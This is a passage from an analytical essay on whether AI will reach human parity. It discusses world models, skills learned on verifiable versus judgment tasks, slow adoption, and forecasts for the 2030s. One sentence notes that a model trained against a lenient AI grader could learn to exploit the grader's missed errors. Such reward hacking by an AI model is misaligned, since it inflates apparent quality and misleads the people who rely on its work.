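where x is the present scene, a is an action and y is the scene that follows. E is a network that condenses a scene into a vector, and P is a network that predicts the next vector. A robot can run P on many possible actions and choose the one that should bring it closest to its goal. In 2025, Meta trained V-JEPA 2, a model of this type, on more than a million hours of video and then 62 hours of robot recordings. It could then control robot arms in unfamiliar laboratories, where they picked up and placed new objects in 65% to 80% of attempts. That is very little robot data for such a result, though the task was simple.

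The best reply to LeCun is that general-purpose models now build world models when a task needs one. ARC Prize reports that Astra invented a compact notation for each game to record where objects were, how they interacted and which moves to make next. In a separate trial where it could run code, Astra wrote programs for the maze game that found routes, simulated fights and predicted the patrols. Another program checked those predictions against what happened. Frontier models also no longer learn from text alone, so an argument about the limits of text applies to them less than it did to GPT-3.

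Gary Marcus, who has argued for years that AI needs explicit world models, felt vindicated by this. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), he accepts that the model seems to be a genuine advance but says the key question is how robust this ability is.

Nothing slips, spills or tears in these games, and only one side moves at a time. In XDOF's test with real robots, even GPT-6.2 Astra failed more than half the time. LeCun's argument fails if it means that such models can't represent a world at all, but it is still a serious argument about touch, cloth and liquids, which no method yet predicts well enough for most household work.

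### From checkable tasks to judgment

The fourth argument is that the skills that models learn through reinforcement learning on verifiable tasks may not carry over to work that needs judgment. In that case, models will keep improving at code and proofs without becoming good managers or nurses.

Patel makes a stronger version of this argument. He thinks a task must also be "grindable", meaning that thousands of copies of a model can attempt it in parallel from the same starting point. Online shopping is hard to grind, even though the result is easy to check, because Amazon would block a thousand agents that kept trying the same checkout. He attributes slow progress in computer use to this problem, and expected much faster progress once AI could build realistic copies of websites to practise on. Scores on computer-use tests have risen quickly in 2026.

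Nobody can build a realistic simulation of an election. Suppose a tactic raises a candidate's chance of winning from 50% to 55%. A campaign would need about 1,600 elections with the tactic and 1,600 without it to detect that reliably from wins and losses alone. A coding agent can make that many attempts in a day. No politician gets that many, yet some become very good at politics, so people must learn in a way that needs far fewer examples. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Patel in November 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people".

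Companies are betting that training models on millions of varied tasks will teach them general problem-solving, such as recovering from errors and making progress on a vague goal. METR found that models improved about as fast on moderately messy tasks as on tidy ones, which supports this bet, but they did poorly on its newer judgment tasks, which is evidence against it.

Astra's results were also uneven. Its ARC-AGI-3 score rose eightfold, but it gained only about 80 Elo points over Sol on one test of long office projects and lost about 80 on GDPval-AA, another test of professional work. An 80-point gap means the stronger model should win about 61% of comparisons. Astra also did worse on scientific programming, which is verifiable, so the split between verifiable work and judgment can't explain all of the unevenness.

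Developers can try to train judgment by having an AI model grade the work. But a model trained against a judge as lenient as the one built for the Remote Labor Index could learn to exploit the errors that judge misses. In a review of the evidence from 2026, Rob Wiblin calls the gap between clean and messy work one of the four biggest open questions in AGI forecasting. Tests of messier work are still rare and odd. In one, AI managers run a real café and deal with its staff, suppliers and official paperwork.

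### "AI as Normal Technology"

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and expect it to transform the economy over decades. New methods must first become products, then people must learn to use them, and then firms must reorganise. American cities had power stations in the 1880s, but factories gained little from electric motors until the 1920s, after owners had replaced layouts designed around a single steam engine.

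This claim is about use, so it could be right even if AI could do every job by 2035. Narayanan and Kapoor also make two claims about ability. They expect that AI won't do much better than trained people at tasks such as forecasting and persuasion, but AI could still match them. They also argue that AI has to learn risky work partly by doing it, and that regulators and caution will limit how fast it can. If so, slow adoption would delay the abilities themselves, and therefore parity. This argument fits well with Patel's about learning on the job.

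Patel disagrees with them about why adoption has been slow. He argued in a 2025 piece for Dwarkesh Podcast that the difficulty of getting humanlike labour out of the models, rather than stodgy management, was keeping big companies from transforming their work with AI. If he is right, firms may adopt AI quickly once it can do whole jobs. Scott Alexander and his AI 2027 co-authors add that earlier technologies could not help to install themselves, whereas a capable AI could write its own training materials and connect itself to a firm's software. The evidence so far is compatible with both views, since revenue from AI has grown much faster than the hours people spend using it.

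In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the two camps agreed that AI will behave like a normal technology until someone builds strong AGI, and that strong AGI would not be normal if companies built and deployed it soon. They therefore disagree mostly about when such abilities will arrive.

### The case for expecting full parity

The most basic reason to expect machines to match people is that the brain is a physical object. It runs on about 20 watts, which ARC Prize estimates would cost 0.6 cents in electricity for a 90-minute test session. Unless brains depend on some process that machines can't reproduce, which few scientists believe, some machine could do the same mental work. The same argument applies to the body and physical work. But we can't infer from this when anyone might build such machines. Physicists have known since the 1930s that fusion powers the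 Sun, for example, but nobody has yet built a fusion power station.

A more informative reason is that one general method has worked in many fields. Neural networks trained on large amounts of data can now write software, prove theorems, predict the shapes of proteins and control robots. Sutton argued in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that used more computation had eventually beaten methods built on human expertise. He doubts that language models are a good example, because they depend heavily on human text. This record makes success in further fields likely, but the timing depends on how fast data and computing power grow. Patel expects growth in training compute to stop driving progress after about 2030, so further progress would have to come from better algorithms.

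The speed at which models have overcome predicted barriers is the only part of the case that directly supports a date for parity. ARC-AGI-1 lasted about five years before a model reached 85%, ARC-AGI-2 less than a year and a half, and ARC-AGI-3 about five months. If models overcame other barriers as quickly, parity in the 2030s would be likely. But a computer could run and score all of these tests, and tests of that kind are the easiest for developers to train towards. Robots cannot yet run a household, and models do not learn a job over months as an employee does.

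Marcus has a bet with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, about ten harder tasks. In September 2026, Marcus knew of no AI that had done any of them. One is to turn proofs from the mathematical literature into a form a computer can check, and the Lean proofs of that autumn suggest that AI can now do much of this. Others, such as writing a book good enough for a Pulitzer Prize, depend on human judges.

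People can doubt current methods without expecting human-level AI to come late, as the AAAI survey also illustrates. In 2015, Sutton gave human-level AI a 50% chance by 2040. Andrej Karpathy, another co-founder of OpenAI, told Patel in October 2025 that AGI was still a decade away, which would mean 2035. Several prominent critics of current methods therefore expect the missing ideas to arrive in time for AI to match people at mental work in the 2030s. Their forecasts are much less useful for predicting when a robot could do a plumber's job.
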